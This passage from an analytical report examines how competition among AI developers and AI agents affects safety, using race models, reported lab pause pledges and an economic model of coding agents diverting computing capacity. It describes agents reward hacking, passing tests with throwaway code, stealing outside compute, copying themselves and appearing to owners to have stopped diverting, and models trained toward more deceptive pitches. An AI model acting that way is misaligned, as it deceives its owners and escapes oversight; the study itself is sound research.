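Even good rules may put safe agents at a disadvantage. Tomašev and colleagues worry that careful checks will make an agent slower and more expensive, so that it loses work to less careful rivals. Suppose an agent with thorough checks charges $4.40 for a job and one without them charges $4. A buyer who can't tell them apart chooses the cheaper one, and the safer agent eventually leaves the market. The first-proposal bias would make this worse, since checks delay the agent's reply.

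The proposal includes safety certificates that would let an agent charge more. This could work when an agent might harm its buyer, who would gladly pay 40 cents to avoid a loss of $1. But if the safety checks behind a certificate mainly protect a stranger's server, the buyer has little reason to pay for them. The market operator would then have to require the certificate or charge uncertified agents for the risk. The risk of a complex task is often hard to estimate in advance, so the operator may not know how much to charge.

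The DeepMind researchers call another difficulty the leakage problem. A completely sealed market can't harm anyone outside it, but agents inside also can't deliver useful work such as a billing program. Any channel that lets this work out could also let an agent send out harmful code or copy abilities that the sandbox was supposed to contain.

Human reviewers may not keep up with the outputs passing through these channels. If 1,000 agents each produce 100 outputs a day, and a person can check one a minute for eight hours, the operator needs more than 200 reviewers. With fewer, it has to delay the work or let some of it through unchecked. A capable agent might also overload the reviewers on purpose, or learn what persuades them.

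The rules also need some central authority to run the registry, hold the deposits and stop the market in an emergency. A company, a government or a group of agents that took control of this authority could switch off the protections or use them against its rivals. Spreading the authority among several bodies reduces that danger but makes it harder to act quickly.

Finally, owners can take their agents elsewhere. A marketplace that requires deposits, checks and redundant data costs more to use than one that doesn't, and the operator of the cheaper one may not pay for the harm its agents cause. Tomašev and colleagues want international standards so that misaligned agents have no safe haven. Without such standards, marketplaces would compete for business partly by weakening their safety rules.

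## The objection that competition creates the danger

A more general objection is that competition causes much of the danger a market is supposed to limit. Marketplaces that win business by weakening their safety rules are one example. A developer that spends less on safety may finish first, so each developer has a reason to spend less than it would without rivals. Competition may also spread the AI systems that are best at winning rather than those that serve people best.

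### Why a developer might cut safety

Suppose a developer is competing for a prize worth $100 billion. Cutting its safety work would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, which is worth $10 billion on average. The cut would also add 2 percentage points to the risk of an accident that costs $1 trillion, so the expected cost to society is $20 billion. The developer would bear only 1 per cent of that cost, or $0.2 billion, so its expected net gain from the cut is $9.8 billion.

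Suppose there are two such developers. Each starts with a 50 per cent chance of winning and bears 1 per cent of the loss from any accident, whoever causes it. The table lists the first developer's expected payoff, then the second's.

| | Second keeps its safety work | Second cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| **First keeps its safety work** | 50 / 50 | 39.8 / 59.8 |
| **First cuts it** | 59.8 / 39.8 | 49.6 / 49.6 |

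Each developer does better by cutting safety work, whatever the other does. But when both cut it, each one's chance of winning returns to 50 per cent, and both are slightly worse off than if they had kept it. Society's expected loss is now 40. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the game between people and AI systems that Salib and Goldstein describe.

The cut no longer benefits the developer if the developer bears at least half of the loss. Nor does it help if customers notice the cut and prefer the rival, because the developer might then lose the 10 points it hoped to gain. A common reply to the objection is that customers will pay for safety they can see. Safety can also be part of performance. An agent that fakes its test results writes bad billing programs, so training it not to cheat makes the product both better and safer, which gives the developer a reason to do it even in a race.

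These replies apply to much of the safety work that protects buyers, but not to the kind of work that the race models are about, such as a month of testing for a fault no customer has ever seen, or precautions that mainly protect strangers.

### More developers and faster development

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) showed how the value of finishing first can weaken a team's incentive to be careful. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds a resource limit to this kind of race, so each firm must divide what it has between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays the firm's arrival.

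When more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for a firm, even after counting the risk of doom, until the number of firms passes a critical level. Beyond that level the expected value is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

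The same cutoff determines whether extra resources raise or lower the risk that AGI is disastrous when it arrives. Giving each firm more money or computing capacity always brings AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, it also lowers the risk, because firms can do more safety work alongside their capability work. Above that size, it raises the risk. A limit on computing capacity might therefore make a crowded industry safer but make developers in a concentrated one less careful. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

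Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race using illustrative numbers. The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Developers choose how much of their computing capacity to use for capability research. Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn, and a catastrophe at any one developer ruins all developers.

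Let v be the amount by which the risk of catastrophe falls if all N developers delay by a month. (Strictly, v measures cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period.) A developer that delays alone lowers the risk by only v/N. It loses r by being paid later and k(N − 1)s/N through worse odds of winning the prize. Here k measures how much a month's head start improves those odds, and s is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. The developer therefore delays only if

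v ≥ Nr + k(N − 1)s.

In Gan's main case, there are three developers, r is 0.25 per cent, k is 7.5 per cent and s is one half. A developer accepts a month's delay only if v is at least 8.25 per cent. If one rule bound all three, they would accept the delay once v reached r, or 0.25 per cent, because none would lose ground to the others.

Three racing developers finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 per cent. The chance is 53 per cent with two racing developers and 81 per cent with four or five. If speed did not help a developer win the prize, three developers would slow down enough to lower the chance of catastrophe to 12 per cent.

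The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and are not forecasts. Gan set k so that the three developers would race at that speed. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest has to be to explain such a race, but it is not independent evidence that the contest is that strong. The share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule that is due to the contest also depends on which change is made first. Removing the contest first closes about 91 per cent of the gap, but if developers first start counting all the risk they add, the contest accounts for only about 39 per cent.

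The effect of adding developers also depends on the assumption that the industry's total risk at a given speed stays the same regardless of the number of developers. If each newcomer instead brings its own fixed risk, existing developers may slow down when it joins. Total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five developers.

### Why a bigger disaster may not stop the race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that developers might keep racing even if the possible disaster were very bad, because a loss that everyone shares can have no effect on the decision.

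Two players could each deploy a powerful AI system. It costs I to deploy and works with probability p, in which case whoever deployed first gets its full value, V. If it fails, each player loses D. The expected payoffs are

first: pV − (1 − p)D − I

second: −(1 − p)D.

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares being first with being second. Being first is better whenever V is greater than I/p, no matter how large D is.

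Suppose p is 0.8, I is 8, D is 100 and V is 20. The player that deploys first can expect to lose 12 and the other 20, so each would rather deploy than let a rival do it. A player would deploy at any V above 10, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 35. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". If D doubles to 200, the lower threshold stays at 10 and the upper one rises to 60, so a worse disaster widens the region.

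The argument compares being first with being second and leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. If both players held back, each would get 0 in this example, which is better than losing 12. Tan contrasts the race with a nuclear standoff, where a side that waits can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war does deter a first strike. The cancellation therefore holds only if each player is convinced that the other will deploy. Tan cites earlier work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the loss from misalignment would exceed the first mover's gain, but thinks their model describes the time before a race has begun. If racing makes opponents more likely to race, as *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues, then a player that races helps to create the threat it is responding to. The paper also argues that the benefits of racing may be smaller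 than they seem.

The loss also has to be the same for everyone, whoever causes it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci's *AI Safety and Competition* (2026) drops this assumption. In its model, a firm that releases an unsafe system is liable for part of the harm, so the loss doesn't cancel. When a system is very likely to be unsafe, neither firm releases it early. At low risk, both may release too soon, because the first to enter the market wins a larger share of it. At intermediate risk, they may wait longer than would maximize their joint profits, because each would rather learn from the other's experience. Competition can therefore also delay release, but firms in this model can withdraw an unsafe system after releasing it, which may be impossible in the disasters Tan has in mind.

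A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has another reason to hurry. With D at 100, suppose it believes that its own system would work with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Deploying first avoids an expected loss of 10, more than the cost of 8, so the developer would deploy even if the system were worth nothing. A larger D strengthens this motive, and each developer may believe that it is the safer one. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

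Dividing the prize more evenly would slow the race. A planner who counted both players' losses would deploy only if V were above 60. The players would use the same threshold if the runner-up received about 42 per cent of V. Tan suggests treaties that share the winnings, but an ordinary market can also leave the runner-up a substantial share. Developers now share the customers for AI systems, which makes the race less dangerous than Tan's extreme case, but this may change if one developer reaches AGI first.

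### Promises to pause and calls to slow down

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it revised the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change fits the race models, because a pause puts a developer at the greatest disadvantage when its rivals are close behind.

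Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could spur a "race to the bottom". He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. He had since changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet.

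He proposed three steps. First, independent evaluators would work inside each leading AI company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which does not require it to go more slowly than its rivals.

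Staff at OpenAI had similar worries. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that his colleague Leo Gao compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said developers had to coordinate to survive it.

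One would expect these statements from people caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation for their own sake, because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. But an established company might also call for rules to keep newcomers out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes this accusation, arguing that only large firms could afford to comply. Companies with either motive would make the same public statements, so the statements are weaker evidence of a race than the withdrawn promise.

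The Hugging Face attack is also a partial test of Tan's model, which predicts that a limited disaster won't slow the race because the winner still takes everything. OpenAI did pause some of its training afterwards, and Amodei cited the attack as a reason to slow down, so the prediction looks too strong. However, OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack, so OpenAI had more reason than its rivals to stop and fix the problem.

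### Can one developer slow down alone?

Anthropic went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that included a limit on how fast AI systems could improve their successors. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the delay was not a response to any incident, and that Amodei described the company's voluntary measures as experiments and did not commit to them permanently.

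So a leading developer can slow down on its own, at least for a while. But the terms of Anthropic's self-imposed speed limit suggest how much competition limits such a slowdown. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own delay is therefore about a sixth to a quarter of the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too. Race models predict a gap of this kind, although Anthropic may also have wanted to try a short wait before a long one.

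It is less clear whether rivals respond by slowing down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. Gan finds that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. When N developers are nearly level, a small slowdown by one makes its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what each developer keeps whether it wins or loses. If the prize is worth less, the rivals speed up. The multiple is 0 for two developers, 3 for three and 15 for five, so rivals are less likely to slow down when there are more developers.

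Amodei replies that competition can also produce a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand and says that customers sometimes have a similar influence.

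A market can reward safety in this way, although the evidence comes from the company itself. Investors didn't punish the November slowdown either. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. A single morning's trading is weak evidence, and the shares had fallen below their initial offering price the week before.

The practices that spread this way are also the ones that job candidates, customers or journalists can see. And a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, so it has to keep racing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into both a race towards safety and a race towards superintelligence, and that this is a bad tradeoff if even the best current safety practices are inadequate. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field. According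 to Diario TI, he also says that self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public.

### Slowing down together

Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent developers from coordinating a pause. That law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to give customers less, and a pause would make customers wait longer for better models. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, Amodei's plan therefore includes an antitrust waiver.

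The agreement would have to limit speed as well as require safety work. In September 2026, six leading technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan calculates that a stronger rule, making every developer spend 25 per cent of its computing capacity on safety instead of 5 per cent, might reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 per cent. The chance would fall further if developers didn't respond by raising their research share from 50 to 75 per cent, which leaves no capacity for customers. A short speed limit might not achieve much either. If the common rule can delay arrival by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is still 47 per cent.

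The speed of AI development is also hard to check. The New Indian Express notes that satellites can count missiles, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies could tell the difference, but only where governments let them in.

Reducing the number of developers would be easier to check, but it would concentrate power. In Gan's model, going from three racing developers to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent. A dissatisfied customer would then have only one alternative, and if both developers made the same mistake, there would be no third to reveal it. The developers' payoffs in the model include neither consumers' gains nor losses to anyone outside the industry, so the result doesn't reflect these disadvantages. A government that relied on the two remaining companies might also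 find it hard to regulate them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but thinks this is a reason to stop entrusting Amodei with so much power.

A common speed limit avoids this problem because it doesn't require any developer to close. Gan suggests another way to keep all the developers in business. If each published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, developers would publish late or keep some findings private. Foreign rivals could use the published findings, and so could anyone who wanted to build a weapon, which is the danger Goldfarb sees in spreading powerful AI widely.

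### Competition as natural selection

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition among companies and armed forces will shape AI systems much as evolution shapes species. Natural selection needs variation, inheritance and differences in how well variants spread. AI development has all three, because developers build many versions, base new ones on those that did well and abandon the rest. Limiting the speed of AI development wouldn't necessarily change which systems succeed.

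Suppose one version of the coding agent asks for approval before each purchase and finishes the billing program in ten hours, while another doesn't ask and finishes in eight. If most firms rent the faster one, its developer will build the next version from it, and rivals will copy it. After several rounds, agents that act without approval may be normal, even though nobody intended this. Hendrycks expects the same process to favour deception and the pursuit of power wherever they help a system to spread.

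Selection can benefit the people doing the selecting. Farmers have been able to breed docile cattle because they decide which animals reproduce. If customers decide which AI systems spread, and can tell good ones from bad, competition should make the systems more useful to them.

In the model by Ely and Szentes, mutant machines take over because people can't tell them from useful ones. Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary machines double in number every two years and mutants double every year. If one machine in 1,000 is a mutant at the start, mutants make up about half of all machines after 20 years and 97 per cent after 30.

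In this example, people don't need to catch every mutant. Ordinary machines grow by about 41 per cent a year, so the mutants' share shrinks if they grow more slowly than that. Removing 30 per cent of them at the end of each year would be just enough. But if the mutants learned to pass inspections, the survivors would be the ones that inspectors were worst at catching.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no AI system deceives anyone or tries to seize power. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over this work, an organisation that keeps people in important roles may fall behind one that doesn't. Each replacement can be sensible for the organisation that makes it, but together they remove organisations' reasons to pay attention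 to people.

This would weaken the most familiar market check, customers' ability to take their money elsewhere, because people who have lost their income have little to spend. Even the owners in Hanson's account would have to rely on the government to keep protecting their property when it no longer needed their taxes or military service. The argument describes a possible long-term process, and its conclusion depends on AI systems replacing people in nearly all of these roles.

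### What happens when models compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025) tested a small version of the selection argument in *Moloch's Bargain*, named after a common metaphor for competition that leaves everyone worse off. Language models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts to compete for the approval of an audience simulated by other language models. The researchers then trained the competing models on the audience's responses and measured how the models changed.

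| Task | Gain in success | Change in harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The harmful content increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The developer of such a model could end up selling a more deceptive product without wanting deception or even knowing about it.

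The percentages are relative increases, so disinformation could nearly triple on social media and still appear in only a small share of posts. The audience was artificial, and real people might respond differently to the same messages. The experiment also does not isolate competition as the cause. A monopolist that trained its model to win an audience's approval might get the same result, although it would have less need to pursue every extra sale.

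The experiment is most informative about customers who can't check what a seller tells them. A real buyer who finds that a product was misdescribed can return it and avoid the seller, so the risk of losing repeat business may discourage some of the deception in the sales task. Voters rarely get such clear feedback, and a reader who enjoys a false post may never learn it was false.

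## Do prices restrain an AI agent that diverts resources?

Price discipline is the restraint that comes from the income an agent gives up when it diverts resources. It matters only if agents do divert resources, and recent measurements suggest that they do.

### How often coding agents chase the score

Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a high score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. Coding agents have many opportunities to do this because developers mostly train them on software problems with hidden tests and reward them when their code passes. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation independent of the developers, found that on hard problems leading models tend to obtain the answer instead of working it out. The models differed in how often they did this and how far they went. Some continued even after recognising they were in a test environment.

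*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) shows what a buyer might receive. The researchers asked agents to write a software library, a set of functions for other programs to use. Agents built too little of the library when they couldn't run the tests. When they could, they passed the tests by writing a throwaway demonstration and left the library itself unused or missing.

*SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' results on two sets of tests across 30 tasks, from a small parser to a whole operating system. The agent can see the tests that check each feature separately, but not the tests that combine features as a real user would. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests and did worse on the hidden ones. The gap grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. Some of this gap may be honest failure rather than diversion, since an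 agent can try to make features work together and not succeed. A buyer who sees only the visible tests can't tell which it is.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counted exploits directly, which makes its results easier to interpret. It found rates from 0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Diversion therefore occurs, but its rate varies between models, and a developer's training choices may matter a great deal.

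These results don't show how many hours agents divert. An agent that cheats on 14 per cent of tasks might spend far more or far less than 14 per cent of its time doing so. The published results also don't show whether agents cheat less when honest work pays more, which price discipline requires. The main source on that question is a theoretical model.

### What the agent gives up

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models an economy of many small, identical firms. Each firm owns computing capacity A and hands it to an AI agent. The agent puts an amount a into useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task such as scoring well in tests. The firm then hires engineers to work with the useful capacity, a. The firm knows the agent's objective but can't control how the agent uses the capacity.

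The agent chooses b to maximise

J = m × Π(a) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

Π(a) is the firm's profit, and m is the share of it that people can expect to keep, allowing for a possible disaster. The other term is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. The weight ψ measures how much the agent cares about this score, and b₀ measures how quickly the opportunities to raise it run out. Once the agent has diverted b₀ units, another unit adds half as much to the score as the first did.

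If the agent diverts anything, it continues until one more unit would be worth the same in either use:

m × Π′(a) = ψ/(b₀ + b).

The left side is the expected profit the agent gives up by diverting another unit, and the right side is what it gains in score. If the left side is already larger for the first unit, the agent diverts nothing, so a misaligned agent can behave exactly as its owner wants.

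To see how the market affects this choice, suppose every agent diverts more. Total output is Y = Ta^γ, where T reflects productivity and the size of the workforce, and γ is the percentage by which output rises when useful capacity rises by 1 per cent. Once wages have adjusted so that everyone has a job, another unit of useful capacity adds

Π′(a) = γY/a = γTa^(γ − 1)

to a firm's profit. Since γ is less than 1, this grows as useful capacity shrinks. The more the agents divert, the more profit each of them gives up by diverting another unit.

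Suppose γ is 0.2, labour's share of output is 0.4, and all the agents cut their useful capacity by half. At the old wage, another unit of useful capacity would add 59 per cent more profit than before, because useful capacity is scarcer. Firms also want fewer engineers, so wages fall by 13 per cent. Lower wages make useful capacity more profitable, so another unit would add 74 per cent more profit than before the cut, rather than 59 per cent.

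Most of the restraint in this example therefore comes from diminishing returns and would exist even if wages never changed. The change in wages adds less restraint and may come too late, because wages can take months to adjust, while a coding agent may decide how to use its next hour in seconds.

### How one economy can have three outcomes

The restraint weakens if diversion can cause a disaster that hurts every firm, such as the failure of software they all rely on. In the model, the probability of this common loss is

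q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where X is total diversion and ξ measures how dangerous it is. If the loss occurs, people keep only a fraction ρ of output, so the share they can expect to keep is m = 1 − (1 − ρ)q.

Each agent is too small to affect this risk noticeably, so it ignores its own contribution. The loss also reduces the firm's income but not the agent's score. An agent that passes a test today keeps its reward even if a disaster next month wipes out the program's income. So when other agents divert more, the expected return from useful work falls, and each agent has a reason to divert more too.

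Pinter's main example sets A and T to 1, labour's share to 0.4, γ to 0.2, b₀ to 0.1, ψ to 0.023, ξ to 5 and ρ to 0.01, so a common loss would destroy 99 per cent of output. With no diversion, output would be 1. The example has three equilibria.

| | Low diversion | Middle | High diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
| Output before any loss | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
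| Chance of the common loss | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Expected consumption | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.015 |
| Extra profit from one more useful unit, before any loss | 0.21 | 0.28 | 1.05 |
| The same profit, multiplied by the share people expect to keep | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

With low diversion, the chance of a loss is 1 − e^(−5 × 0.03), or about 14 per cent. People can expect to keep 86 per cent of an output of 0.99, so their expected consumption is about 0.86. With high diversion, a loss is almost certain, and people can expect to keep little more than 2 per cent of an output of 0.66.

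Scarcity still makes useful units more profitable, and another one would add five times as much profit in the high-diversion equilibrium as in the low-diversion one. But people are so unlikely to keep this profit in the high-diversion equilibrium that its expected value there is only about an eighth as large. Without the common risk, the same agents would divert about 1.4 per cent of capacity, and this would be the only equilibrium.

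Agents' expectations of one another determine which equilibrium occurs. Suppose they guess the total diversion, act on that guess, and use the result as their next guess. A first guess below 35 per cent eventually leads to 3 per cent diversion, and one above 35 per cent leads to 87 per cent. Expectations could also change in other ways, and the model doesn't explain how a real economy would move from one equilibrium to another.

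Pinter gives a test that can rule out multiple equilibria. There is only one if

ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀)/(4(1 − γ)) < 1.

In the example, the left side is 5 × 0.99 × 1.1/3.2, or about 1.7, so the test doesn't guarantee a single equilibrium. An economy that fails the test can still have only one. For example, raising ψ far enough leaves only a high-diversion equilibrium, but the economy still fails the test because the test doesn't involve ψ.

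A small change in the agents' aims can therefore have a large effect. If ψ, the weight on test scores, is below about 0.0167, no agent diverts anything. Between 0.0167 and 0.020, there is one equilibrium with zero diversion and two with positive diversion. As ψ rises by 18 per cent, from 0.023 to 0.0272, diversion in the low equilibrium rises from 3 to about 15 per cent. That equilibrium then disappears, leaving only one at about 90 per cent. An owner who saw diversion rise gradually from 3 to 15 per cent would have little reason to expect a jump to about 90 per cent.

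All this depends on the agent's score being safer than the firm's income. If a disaster reduced both by the same proportion, their relative value wouldn't change, and the common risk would no longer encourage diversion. But diversion would still make the disaster more likely.

### Why firms may buy too much AI capacity, or too little

So far, the firms' capacity has been fixed. When owners choose how much capacity to buy, they take wages and the common risk as given. But if they all buy more, wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and encourages diversion. More diversion raises the common risk, which encourages still more diversion and makes people more likely to suffer the loss itself.

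For these reasons, owners in the one-sector model buy too much capacity, except in an unstable equilibrium like the middle one above. In an example with a less severe loss, the market installs one unit of capacity, while people would be best off with about 0.86. At one unit, the marginal cost of capacity is 0.200 and its marginal benefit to people is only 0.141, both measured in welfare.

With two sectors, firms in one of them may install too little capacity. Suppose one group of firms makes software, another makes devices, and consumers want products that combine the two. The software agents divert 61 per cent of their capacity, and the device agents only 0.25 per cent. If the device firms install more capacity, they make more devices, and software becomes relatively scarce. The price of software rises, so the software agents return some of their time to useful work. Each extra unit of device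 capacity reduces total diversion by about 0.02 units, whereas each extra unit of software capacity increases it by about 0.63.

In this example, a small tax on software capacity makes people better off, but one on device capacity makes them worse off. Taxing both at the same rate helps only slightly. A tax equal to a tenth of the average marginal cost of installing capacity benefits people as much as a 0.047 per cent increase in consumption would.

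The result is fairly robust to changes in how much weight the agents give their scores. Expanding device capacity slightly still helps in 25 of the 27 combinations Pinter tried, although it reduces total diversion in only 14 of them. But if producers can easily use devices in place of software, extra device capacity no longer reduces total diversion. If the device agents take long enough to run out of ways to raise their scores, the expansion does more harm than good. A regulator would have to know a lot about each industry to set such taxes correctly.

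Price discipline also varies over time, and is strongest just after a disaster, when much of the harm has already occurred. In a version of the model where people save to buy AI capacity, a disaster that destroys 20 per cent of income leaves them with 20 per cent less capacity in the next period. Useful capacity is then scarcer, so agents divert less, and the chance of another disaster falls from 4.9 to 3.0 per cent. That chance rises again as people rebuild.

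### More checking and common control

An owner could also pay to check the agent's work, for example with hidden tests that make it harder to earn credit for bad code. In the model, checking lowers ψ. This reduces diversion, but people aren't necessarily better off if every firm checks more.

Each owner assumes wages will stay the same when deciding how much checking to buy. But when all firms check more, their agents do more useful work, and the firms compete for the same engineers. Wages rise, useful computing becomes less profitable, and the agents return fewer hours than the owners paid for. Owners therefore spend slightly too much on checking if there is no common risk. If there is one, checking also makes a disaster less likely, which may or may not outweigh the wasted money.

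In the example with three equilibria, lowering ψ by 13 per cent, to 0.020, would make zero diversion possible and remove a 14 per cent chance of disaster. Lowering it by about 28 per cent would also eliminate the high-diversion equilibrium. Pinter also finds that, when there is a common risk, firms can generally make people better off by moving a little money from capacity to checking, which reduces diversion without any loss of useful output.

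Many firms may also rent their agents from one provider, whose software decides how all of them use their capacity. This common controller is large enough to affect wages and the common risk, and Pinter assumes that it gives weight to its clients' profits as well as the scores. It has an incentive to divert more than independent agents would, because diversion lowers the wages its clients pay, but also an incentive to divert less, because diversion puts all its clients' income at risk.

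Either reason can outweigh the other. With the numbers from the main example, a single controller for the whole economy would divert nothing, because the risk to its clients' income would be far greater than any gain in score. Without the common risk, it would divert about 8 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent for independent agents.

This is a problem for the view that rivalry makes AI systems safer. The agents are equally misaligned in both cases, and the high-diversion equilibrium exists only because each agent is so small that it ignores the risk it adds. But a controller that optimized only for the scores would have no reason to limit diversion, and it would control every firm's capacity.

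### Twelve guesses from AI models

The numbers in these examples are illustrative. To find more realistic ones, Pinter gave four AI models (Grok 4.7, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5) a hypothetical case in which 10,000 software firms use coding agents for a year. Each model was asked three times to estimate how much the agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10 per cent of their time, and how much income people would keep after such a loss.

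Under the central estimates, the economy always has a single equilibrium. Agents divert between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, and the chance of a common loss is between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. The common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

These figures are not evidence that agents divert little, because the AI models supplied a low figure for diversion without common risk and Pinter's equations returned a slightly higher one. The models had no measurements of this imaginary economy, and their answers used different definitions of diversion. Some referred to cheating on tests inside a firm, while others included actions that affected shared systems. The twelve answers came from four models, and different models tend to make the same mistakes, so the answers are far from independent. Pinter could not verify the exact versions of the models, and some of the later answers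 mentioned earlier messages, although each was supposed to come from a fresh conversation.

The models' more pessimistic answers give very different results. The models also described 36 scenarios, and in two of these the chance of a common loss is high, at about 68 per cent in one and 83 per cent in the other. Pinter could produce three equilibria again by combining values within one model's ranges, although no model had proposed that combination. The exercise shows only which quantities someone would have to measure.

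### What if the agent doesn't care about income?

Prices restrain the agent only because it cares about the firm's profit. In the main example, an agent that cared 16 per cent less about profit would behave as if ψ had risen above 0.0272, so only the high-diversion equilibrium would remain. An agent that didn't care about profit would divert everything, whatever the wage or the price of software.

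An agent might care about profit if it pays for the agent's computing time, but *Coding or Cheating?* describes training that rewards an agent for passing tests, not for its owner's earnings. A developer could try to reward agents according to their clients' revenue, but revenue may arrive months after the agent finishes a program, and it depends on many other things. The agent in the model also correctly foresees wages, the firm's hiring and the common risk, which no real agent can do.

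The model also leaves out some ways that real owners can restrain an agent. A firm that finds its agent diverting resources can stop it, refuse to pay for more computing time or switch to another developer. Pinter names such switching as a possible further source of discipline. Real agents might therefore divert less than the model predicts if their owners notice the diversion. *SpecBench* suggests that owners who rely on visible tests often won't notice it, especially in large projects.

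### What if it can steal or copy itself?

In the model, the firm loses every hour the agent diverts. An agent that can get computing time elsewhere doesn't have to take it from the firm. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that agents can break into systems outside their owner's control.

In the low-diversion equilibrium, diverting another unit costs the agent about 0.18 in expected profit. If one agent could instead steal computing time from outside the firm for its unauthorised task, and the risk of getting caught made each stolen unit cost it a tenth as much, it would steal about 1.2 units, more than the firm's entire capacity. It would also return the firm's own hours to useful work, because stolen hours would cost it less. The firm's output would rise slightly, and the agent would appear to its owner to have stopped diverting.

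An agent might also buy more computing time honestly. The runaway coding agent that earns $8 from an hour costing $4 pays the market price for everything it uses, and its profit pays for its growth. Prices would eventually restrain it if its purchases raised the price of an hour to $8, but by then it would have outbid everyone who valued an hour at less than that.

Copying weakens the restraint even if total computing capacity stays the same. In the low-diversion equilibrium, an agent diverts little partly because it soon runs out of the easiest ways to raise its score. Suppose each agent runs one copy of itself on the firm's existing capacity, the copy has its own tests to pass, and the agent cares equally about both scores. The copy starts with a fresh set of easy ways to raise its score. In the main example, this eliminates the low-diversion equilibrium and leaves only one equilibrium,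 with about 95 per cent diversion.

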